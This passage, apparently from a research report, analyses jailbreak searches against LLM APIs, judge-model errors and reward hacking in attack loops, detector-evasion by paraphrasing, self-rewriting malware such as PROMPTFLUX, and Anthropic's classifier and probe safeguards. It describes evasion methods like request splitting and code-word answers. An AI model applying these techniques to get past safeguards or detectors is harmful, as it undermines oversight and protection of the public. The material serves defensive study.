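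Vague refusals would add to these difficulties. OpenAI admits that its checks may flag legitimate security research. A researcher whose request is blocked can appeal or apply for special access, but may not know to do so if the error doesn't identify the cybersecurity filter as the cause. Anthropic advises developers to retry refused requests on another of its models, which they can do only if their software recognises a refusal.

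An API that withholds information from attackers also withholds it from outside safety researchers. For instance, they could not repeat Kaneko and Baldwin's full comparison on GPT-6 Astra, because its API returns neither token probabilities nor raw reasoning. Providers could give approved researchers fuller responses, but they would then decide who gets to check their safeguards.

### What hiding the extras cannot prevent

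A provider cannot withhold the model's answers, because customers pay for them, and attacks such as PAIR and TAP need only those answers. RedDarwin's ten-call attack worked on GPT-5.6 Sol even though OpenAI does not return that model's raw reasoning.

An attacker can prepare on an open-weight model, as RedDarwin's example suggests, and see every token probability and all of the reasoning there. Limiting an API's feedback makes the search on the target harder but does not affect this preparation.

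The restrictions are still worthwhile where they have little effect on ordinary users, because they make an attacker more likely to need hundreds of calls that the provider can observe.

### Would random responses confuse an attacker?

Providers can also spoil the feedback by making it unreliable. However, Kaneko and Baldwin found in two tests that attackers needed more calls when a model's answers were less random. They changed settings that control how freely the model chooses its words, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 in one test and making the model ignore more of the less likely words in the other.

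The researchers conclude that varied answers leak more information. But a more predictable model may also give fewer harmful answers by luck, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that random answers protect a model. Providers increasingly control the temperature themselves. OpenAI, for example, does not let customers set it while a GPT-6 model is reasoning.

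A random filter has the same weakness if it makes a fresh decision on each attempt, because an attacker can resend a blocked prompt until it gets through. A filter that always made the same decision about the same text would force the attacker to find a new prompt.

Randomness makes it harder for an attacker to tell which prompts are better. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a prompt that gets through 1% of the time from one that gets through 2% would take about 2,300 attempts with each. But the worse prompt would get through about 23 times during that test, so an attacker who needs only one harmful answer would have it long before the test ended.

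One drawback of a predictable filter is that a prompt that gets past it once will keep working until the provider changes the filter. Random decisions would make such a prompt less reliable, which could matter to an attacker who needs many successes in a row and cannot retry. For most jailbreaks, though, the attacker can send the prompt again if it fails.

Adding noise to a reported score works better than making the decision itself random, because it confuses the attacker without letting more requests through. But averaging n independent readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so a patient attacker can recover the score. Providers can avoid this problem by not reporting a score.

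Providers with several filters face a similar choice between picking one at random for each request and running them all. Suppose there are two filters and a prompt gets past only one of them. If the provider picks at random, the prompt gets through half the time, so resending it soon works. If the provider runs both and blocks whatever either one flags, the prompt never gets through, but the provider has to run two checks on each request and may block more harmless requests.

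Randomness is more useful for choosing which requests to inspect afterwards. If a provider closely reviews a random 5% of requests, a search that makes 100 calls has a 99.4% chance of having at least one reviewed, and that chance rises with each additional call.

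## When the attacker's own scoring goes wrong

However much an API discloses, the attacker still has to decide whether each answer is any good. Most automated attacks use a judge model to score the answers. The score is only a proxy for what the attacker wants, such as instructions that work, so a search that optimizes heavily for it can end with answers that score well but are useless.

### Rising marks, stalled essays

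Pan and colleagues measured this gap in their essay loop, which involved no attack. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays using the judge's rubric. Three people marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its marks roughly agreed with the human marks on the original versions. Over five rounds, the judge's marks climbed and then levelled off, while the human marks soon stalled and fell in the last round. The two sets of marks kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. According to the paper, no earlier study had found such a split between a judge and people who applied the same rubric to the same goal.

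GPT-3.5's marks stayed close to the human ones when it read one essay at a time, without the history of earlier rounds, so poor marking alone doesn't explain the gap. Its marks diverged from the human ones when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When author and judge saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, which may have been too few to detect a real gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that one model playing both roles with the same history comes to misread the rubric in the same way in each role. GPT-4 also marked too generously, but the human marks for its later essays rose as well.

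An attacker could therefore use a separate judge that reads only the latest answer. That should help, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because the history-free judge had no influence on the essays and so the loop had no way to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers who build attacks don't always separate the roles. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports trying both a small open model and the target itself as the judge, because a strong evaluator may not be available.

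Newer systems still have this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser that found which keywords its judge scored highly, then rewrote the target's prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score without adding anything to the explanations. The researchers had tuned the judge on 15 examples until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9%. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which the score used to accept changes rose while independently measured correctness fell.

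Attack loops fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against a defence called StruQ, and it earned high scores by repeating a string until the model echoed it. The attacker was exploiting a known tendency of language models, so its scores are weak evidence about the defence.

### Where quality peaks

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) works out the mathematics for a simple case, best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This creates a winner's curse, as in an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more answers the program draws, the more likely it is to pick one that the judge has scored too highly.

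Rank all possible answers by their score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the true quality at that position. The winner among n random answers has position u with density n × u^(n−1), so its expected quality is

Q(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

If quality has a peak, it lies where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

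∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

Suppose that r(u) = u − u^100. Quality then follows the score closely for about the bottom 95% of answers and collapses to zero at the very top, where the judge is most wrong. The equation gives a peak at n = 10:

| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's average position by score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 |
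| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.09 |

Someone who watches only the middle column sees steady progress. By 100 draws they have lost everything they gained.

Khalaf and colleagues call this decline inevitable, but their theorem shows only that quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If the judge ranks the best answers correctly, extra draws always help. In their experiments, quality rose and then fell in some runs with small reward models (models trained to score answers), although a larger reward model, not people, judged that quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on school mathematics problems with several reward models.

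Finding the peak requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n starts from such a sample, and an attacker who cannot tell good answers from bad ones cannot make one.

Many jailbreak searches stop at the first answer the judge flags, so the calculation changes. Suppose each attempt truly succeeds with probability p, and the judge catches every success but also flags a share f of the failures. The answer that ends the search is then genuine with probability

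p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If an attacker's judge recognizes every successful attack but also marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, 83% of the successes it reports are real when 20% of attempts succeed, but only 17% are real when 1% succeed. A stronger safeguard therefore makes the judge's reports of success less reliable, even though the judge has not changed, because fewer attempts succeed.

### Empty successes

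Some published jailbreaks have turned out to be largely false positives. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many earlier judges had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

The StrongREJECT judge also asks whether the answer is useful. A language model decides whether the target refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

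(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and a rating prompt from the PAIR paper overrated them by 0.15. OpenAI's Moderation API underrated them by 0.16. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01 on average. The phrase search also tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

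The choice of judge still matters as much in 2026. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
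| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks on two of the measures and last on the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest, since the classifier rejected every fictional scenario while the rubric accepted more than a third. The rubric's figures also need caution because nobody had validated the model that applied it, and the same model had written the persuasion prompts and judged PAIR's attempts during the search.

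### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model with its safety training removed, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers in this one. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

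Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned this loss into a measure. Because dangerous answers are hard to mark, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did this through instructions, through further training, or by rewording school mathematics so that it appeared to be about bombs or drugs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the results. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

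(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

"Accuracy after" covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so a weak attack that often fails doesn't count as a high tax.

On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B solved 94% of the problems without restrictions but fewer than one in ten when jailbroken with PAIR, a relative drop of about 91%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. PAIR had been among the most effective jailbreaks by StrongREJECT's scoring. Both results can be true because an answer may be specific and convincing but wrong.

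PAIR rewrites the request, so it may lose details that a mathematics problem needs. Lost details can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the researchers told TAP's attacker to leave the core of each question alone and the model still lost over 40% of its accuracy on the hardest problems.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger Llama models, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, and much of the difference arose because stronger models could decode it.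 Opus 4.6 lost only 2% with a jailbreak that used an automated search for text that gets past Anthropic's safeguard classifiers.

Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, it fell by 40% on average.

These figures may understate what an ordinary attacker loses. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and used the answer key to pick the best. They also left out attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, as in PAIR, so their results don't show whether that method still causes a large loss on strong models. They nonetheless advise developers not to count on the loss in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That advice is sound because the loss shrank quickly between models from the same company.

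### Can anyone check the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, used StrongREJECT's trained judge to pick out the apparent successes, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts show that people rated only 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. Four other safety judges did little better than chance at telling harmful answers from harmless ones in a balanced sample.

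This result is compatible with StrongREJECT's small errors in 2024 because the conditions were very different. Some of the attacks behind this result made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and when real successes are rare, most of the attempts that even an accurate judge marks as successes are failures. The test also left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so its results describe how judges perform on difficult cases, which are what a long search tends to end with.

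More optimisation didn't help the attacks much, as human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat while the searches went on. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues had avoided counting false alarms as successes in their own Best-of-N study by reading every flagged answer.

Human checks are also limited by budget and expertise. Souly and colleagues spent their entire $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labels recorded whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful. It takes an expert to judge whether such code would run or whether a chemical procedure would work.

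Panels of judges are cheaper, but they help only if their members make different mistakes. For some requests in the same study, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, three judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped. Franco's panel of five required four votes, which guards against one lenient judge but not against mistakes that all five share.

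Comparing a jailbroken model's answer with one from an unrestricted version of the same model measures only how much the jailbreak itself has damaged the answer. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to unrestricted versions for this comparison. Someone still has to mark both answers, so the method works best where the correct result is known. It is of little use to attackers, who would not need a jailbreak if they had an equally capable unrestricted model.

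Testers can sometimes replace the judge with a fixed rule. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In early tests, human reviewers confirmed fewer of the attacker's apparent wins than its rewards had suggested. Some of the false wins were service failures or refusals that the judge had misread, and in others the model had broken a different rule from the one under test. The bank's system now discards empty replies. To test whether an attack has extracted hidden instructions, it looks for runs of text in the reply that match the original instructions. An outsider cannot copy that check without already having the instructions.

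### Who is misled, and when

Published success rates may therefore overstate harm, but no single correction fits them all, because the error depends on the judge, the attack and the number of attempts. Some judges also miss real successes. New studies still report results from unchecked judges. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts partly harmful answers as harmful. The researchers chose this rule after the judge's results were available, and they had not yet compared either of their two judges with human labels. Success rates need particular caution when the judge also guided the search, as in Shamsi and colleagues' experiment.

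The same errors give some protection against an attacker without expertise. Such an attacker may receive a fluent, detailed procedure with one wrong step, see that their judge gives it the top score, and stop searching. Discovering the mistake could take materials, time and a failed real-world attempt. An expert would notice more of these errors but needs the model's help less. The protection weakens as models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes.

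Errors in the attacker's scoring protect providers least when a program can check the result. An attacker who wants working code can run it on their own machine instead of relying on a judge's opinion. If the code fails, the error message shows the proposer what to repair, and this kind of outside feedback improved results in the harmless loops. Mechanical checks can also go wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with access to the file system read answers left over from earlier evaluations, but whoever runs the test can prevent this by isolating the program and running it again. Software that detects machine-written text also provides an automatic score, at least for an attacker who only wants to evade it.

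## Optimising outputs to evade detectors

An attacker who only wants to get past a detector needs no jailbreak and can use the detector's verdict as the loop's score. The verdict is quick and easy to get, and it is accurate by definition because passing is the goal. False successes are therefore unlikely, although a text can pass and still be useless for its real purpose.

### Detectors of machine-written text

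Schools and websites use detectors to estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write pairs of texts. A detector picked the more human-looking text in each pair, and the researchers trained the model to favour texts like it. This method has the same objective as a refinement loop but is not one, because it changes the model's weights.

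The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A constraint kept the trained model close to the original, and the table shows the results with an OpenAI detector as the researchers loosened that constraint. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts human text, so lower is better.

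| Constraint | Detector's AUROC | Perplexity | GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.84 | 8.7 | – |
| Tight | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| Medium | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| Loose | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

With the loose constraint, the detector scored machine text as more likely to be human-written than actual human text, but the writing got worse. The small gains in quality under the tighter constraints are doubtful, since human raters tended to judge the writing as worse.

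The results against commercial detectors are less clear than the paper's conclusions suggest. Training against Originality lowered its AUROC from 0.99 to 0.62, but GPTZero and Winston were close to guessing before any training, at 0.57 and 0.53. The paper also reports that training against OpenAI's detector lowered the AUROC of commercial detectors by 0.15 on average. Its table implies about 0.08, all of it from Originality, which has a similar design to OpenAI's detector. The average for the other three did not change.

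In a test on creative writing, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, Originality caught 89% of a small chat model's stories before training, 32% after one round of training and 23% after two. If one in ten stories submitted to a school came from this model, honest students would receive 9% of the accusations before the training and 28% after two rounds. In a separate test with OpenAI's detector, fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to train an evasive model. A commercial service typically charges less than $150 for that many queries.

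### Evasion without training

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), an open model, Llama 3 8B, rewrites a finished text while a detector guides its choice of words. The method doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers tested the rewritten texts on eight detectors, two of which look for watermarks, statistical patterns that a provider can hide in its model's choice of words.

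At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of machine texts that the detectors caught fell by 88% on average, compared with 30% for plain paraphrasing. However, five of the eight had caught fewer than a third of the texts before any attack. These are the shares that the three stronger ones caught:

| Detector | Original text | Plain paraphrase | Detector-guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
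| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

A different detector, OpenAI's, guided the rewriting, so an attacker may not need access to the detector they want to evade. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all come to model human writing in similar ways, but Nicks and colleagues' uneven results indicate that this doesn't hold for every pair of detectors.

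GPT-4o rated the rewritten texts slightly lower in quality than plain paraphrases, at 4.48 out of 5 on average against 4.75. Cheng and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, but with 100 texts in each group, their standard deviations imply that it is probably real. GPT-4o's ratings are also a weak guide to what a reader would notice. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained models to shift their writing style, which reduced detectors' performance by between 5 and 35 percentage points on average. Gemma's texts were harder for detectors to recognise than Llama's, but easier for human annotators.

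Rewriting without a detector's guidance is much less effective at evading detection. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a very small Qwen model rewrite ChatGPT's answers in a more casual style. Light rewriting never made the answers harder to detect, apparently because the Qwen model added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting moved the detection scores towards the borderline but didn't make the answers look clearly human. A stronger rewriting model might do better.

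The detector's feedback therefore seems to matter more here than feedback did in some of the jailbreak studies. But Cheng and colleagues compared their method with paraphrasing that didn't use a detector. A fairer baseline would be to generate many plain paraphrases and keep the one that scores best against the detector.

### Malware that calls a language model

Antivirus programs recognise many malicious files by their code, so malware authors have long rewritten their code to make it look new. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, lists five malware families that use a language model or contain prompts aimed at one. Google had seen three in real operations and called the other two experimental.

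Of the five, only PROMPTFLUX, one of the experimental ones, rewrites itself to avoid detection. One version contained a request for Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. But its author had switched off a function for updating the program, and Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device.

PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, was used in real attacks by Russian military hackers against Ukraine. It queried an open Qwen model for commands to collect documents and system information. These attacks used the model to supply commands, so they are not evidence that an optimised disguise works.

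PROMPTFLUX is also not a complete refinement loop, because it requests new code but gets no feedback on whether a scanner would catch it. Its author may have done this check by hand. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, probably to test them.

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar behaviour involving HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs a second program. One VirusTotal account submitted many samples with small changes between them. Google took this as a sign of a single developer or small group, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage.

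The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations and padded with harmless AI-written code to disguise them. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. The programs' use in real attacks doesn't show that the padding fooled a scanner, and Google still called such uses of AI "often experimental".

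The security company Palo Alto Networks found little AI-linked malware in the wild. Its report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples, including some that merely used an AI product's name. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's protection software, and its products blocked every sample that would have reached a customer. But the count covers only malware that somebody had already identified, so it would miss the most successful evasive code.

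Attackers have since automated other parts of their work. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a shift from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. One such tool, exploit_agent, studies software updates to find the flaws they fix, then writes attacks on computers that have not installed the updates. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found stolen data on the tool's server but did not disclose how many organisations the tool had breached. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. For now, attackers seem to gain more from speed than from disguising their attacks better.

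### Messages tuned to their readers

A loop can also score a message by how people respond to it. El and Zou studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), using sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote competing versions, and GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between them. They then trained the models on the winning versions, in some runs together with the audience's comments. Like Nicks and colleagues, El and Zou trained the model instead of refining one message.

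With the simulated audience, the trained Llama model's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. When real people chose between the two models' pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulation predicted human choices very well in this case, though people only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy and spent no money. El and Zou did not repeat the human test for elections or social media.

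The training also made some messages less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o, used as a checker, found misrepresentation in 2.28% of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular after training but contained less disinformation, so greater appeal does not always require more falsehood.

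The paper's abstract describes the trade-off as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. That gain was a lead in head-to-head choices, not a change in sales.

The earlier experiments with tweets, which also relied on simulated readers, are still the closest evidence for an attacker with a closed model. The human result from *Moloch's Bargain* makes simulated readers a more credible way to score outputs, at least for product descriptions.

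A phishing message, which tries to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, has to get past a spam filter as well as persuade its reader. In its February report, Google describes attackers using models to remove the clumsy grammar that used to give such messages away, and to keep up believable conversations. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get a response. The models improved the attackers' drafts and research, but Google does not describe these attackers scoring versions by how many victims replied, so the cases do not show that optimised phishing works better.

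### What slows the loop

The method in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* can query its guiding detector thousands of times for a single text. This is practical with a downloaded copy of the detector but expensive and conspicuous through a paid service. An attacker without a copy has to optimise against a similar detector and hope that the text also evades the intended one.

Spam filters usually give even less feedback. A sender can learn whether a test message reached an inbox they control, but not necessarily why it failed. Filters can also use the sender's history and the links in a message, which stay the same when a model rewords the text.

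Real readers respond slowly and rarely. Suppose one version of a phishing email gets replies from 5% of recipients and another from 6%. By the usual statistical standards, an attacker would need to send each version to about 8,200 people to detect the difference, and any of those people could report it. A simulated audience responds immediately, but the attacker is then optimising for a proxy again.

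The optimised output also has to keep its meaning or function. Nicks and colleagues lowered GPTZero's AUROC to 0.06 in one run, but the model's text was nonsense. Rewritten malware may still work, but changing only the code's appearance does little against a scanner that monitors the program's behaviour, because the program still has to perform the same harmful actions, such as stealing files.

A mail service or antivirus company can update its detector after an attacker has finished and scan old messages and files again, whereas a teacher may check an essay only once. Nicks and colleagues argue that updates give no lasting protection because an attacker can train against each new detector, and they advise against relying on text detectors at all. Their advice is sound where a flag alone could get a student punished. It is less convincing where a service can combine a weak signal from the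 text with other evidence and the attacker has to pay for each new round.

An operator can't simply make the detector stricter, either. Nicks and colleagues cite Vanderbilt University, which switched off its AI detector because even a false positive rate of 1% would have affected too many students.

### What each side can see

The model's provider and the detector's operator see different parts of the search:

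| Misuse | Model provider | Detector's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising machine-written text | Editing requests, or nothing if the attacker rewrites with their own model | The final text, and any drafts the attacker tests |
| Disguising malware | Requests for code, sometimes with a stated purpose | Uploaded files, and what the program does on protected computers |
| Phishing | Requests to write or improve a message | The sender, links, number of recipients and complaints |

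A provider can act when a request states its purpose. PROMPTFLUX's prompts explicitly requested code to evade antivirus software, and Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets, then strengthened Gemini and its classifiers against such requests. HONESTCUE's prompt was harder to recognise as a threat. Google said it was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to be considered malicious without the surrounding malware. Monitoring across accounts may reveal a pattern that no single request does, but the provider still doesn't see the detector's verdicts unless the attacker includes them in the prompt.

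The detector's operator can more easily notice the search, because a series of nearly identical files or essays with steadily improving scores is unusual. The operator can limit how often a customer submits similar material, or return a plain verdict instead of a precise score. These measures fail if the attacker has a private copy of the detector or uses a substitute, and a free public detector can serve as either.

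A watermark lets a provider recognise its model's text without knowing what the customer wanted. But in Cheng and colleagues' test, even plain paraphrasing with another model hid 70% of the texts with the KGW watermark. Watermarks are therefore more useful for identifying careless copying than for catching someone who is trying to avoid detection.

When outputs are meant to persuade, there may be no detector to evade. A company that tunes its advertisements for sales may never ask for a false claim, and its requests look like ordinary marketing work. El and Zou point to the US law against deceptive trade practices, which applies to the seller. The seller can check each claim against the product before publishing it, while the model's provider may have only the seller's description.

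The PROMPTFLUX case shows the value of combining what the detector and the model provider can each see. Google's researchers found the malware by searching VirusTotal uploads for code that contacted Gemini, and the file contained the Gemini API key it used. Because Google runs both services, it could use this evidence to act against the Gemini user. When separate companies run the detector and the model, the antivirus firm has to pass the key to the model provider, which can then disable it. Neither approach would work against malware that used an open model on the attacker's own server.

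## Blocking individual requests and answers

A provider can judge each conversation on its own content and try to stop a harmful answer before the customer receives it. Safety training teaches the target model to refuse harmful requests. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check the request, the answer or both, and block what looks harmful. Activation probes check for signs of harm in the numbers the target model computes as it reads and writes.

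| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | As the model answers | None |
| Input classifier | The request | Before the answer starts | Running another model, usually a smaller one |
| Output classifier | The answer as it appears | At any point in the answer | Running another model, usually a smaller one |
| Activation probe | The target's internal activations | Before or during the answer | Almost none |

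A jailbreak has to get past every layer. If the model complies with a share m of an attacker's prompts, and the classifiers miss a share c of the harmful answers that result, the chance of success per attempt is

p = m × c.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without its first generation of classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so c was about 5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average with the classifiers, instead of just over one without them.

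That is a large improvement, but not enough to stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each failed attempt carried a 1% risk of losing the account, this attacker would still have an 82% chance of succeeding before that happened. A real attacker might do better if they adapt their prompts, or worse if they resend prompts that a classifier always blocks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

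*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built that first generation. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They trained the classifiers on the results together with a pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

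The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold. The output classifier has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can't take back text the customer has already received.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This is a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't check them. The ten test questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

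The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. One report seemed to show a success, but only because a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions. The researchers then trained a more practical set of classifiers and tested it automatically on jailbreaks left out of the training data. The model alone refused 14% of these, and the system with classifiers refused over 95%. The new classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The paper's abstract reports these increases alongside the hours of human testing, but that testing was done on the prototype. According to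 Anthropic, a bug-bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers got around classifiers that check requests and answers separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. Both methods can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

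Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. It cost 50% more to run than the two it replaced. To save money, they had a smaller model check everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to the better classifier. The smaller model can raise many false alarms without annoying customers because it only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them.

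In the final version, a probe does the first check. At each token, it multiplies the activations from every layer of the target by learned weights and sums the results to get a score. For a target with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels cover whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge an answer as it appears. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm, and weighted the training error at token t by

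w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k),

where z_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. Most of the weight falls on the tokens that the probe rates most harmful. A low-scoring opening therefore has little effect on training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the classifier and combines the two:

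final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe's mistakes were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' mistakes were with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to compare them, so the results slightly overstate how well the combinations work.

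They also paid people to attack each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows costs relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
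|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
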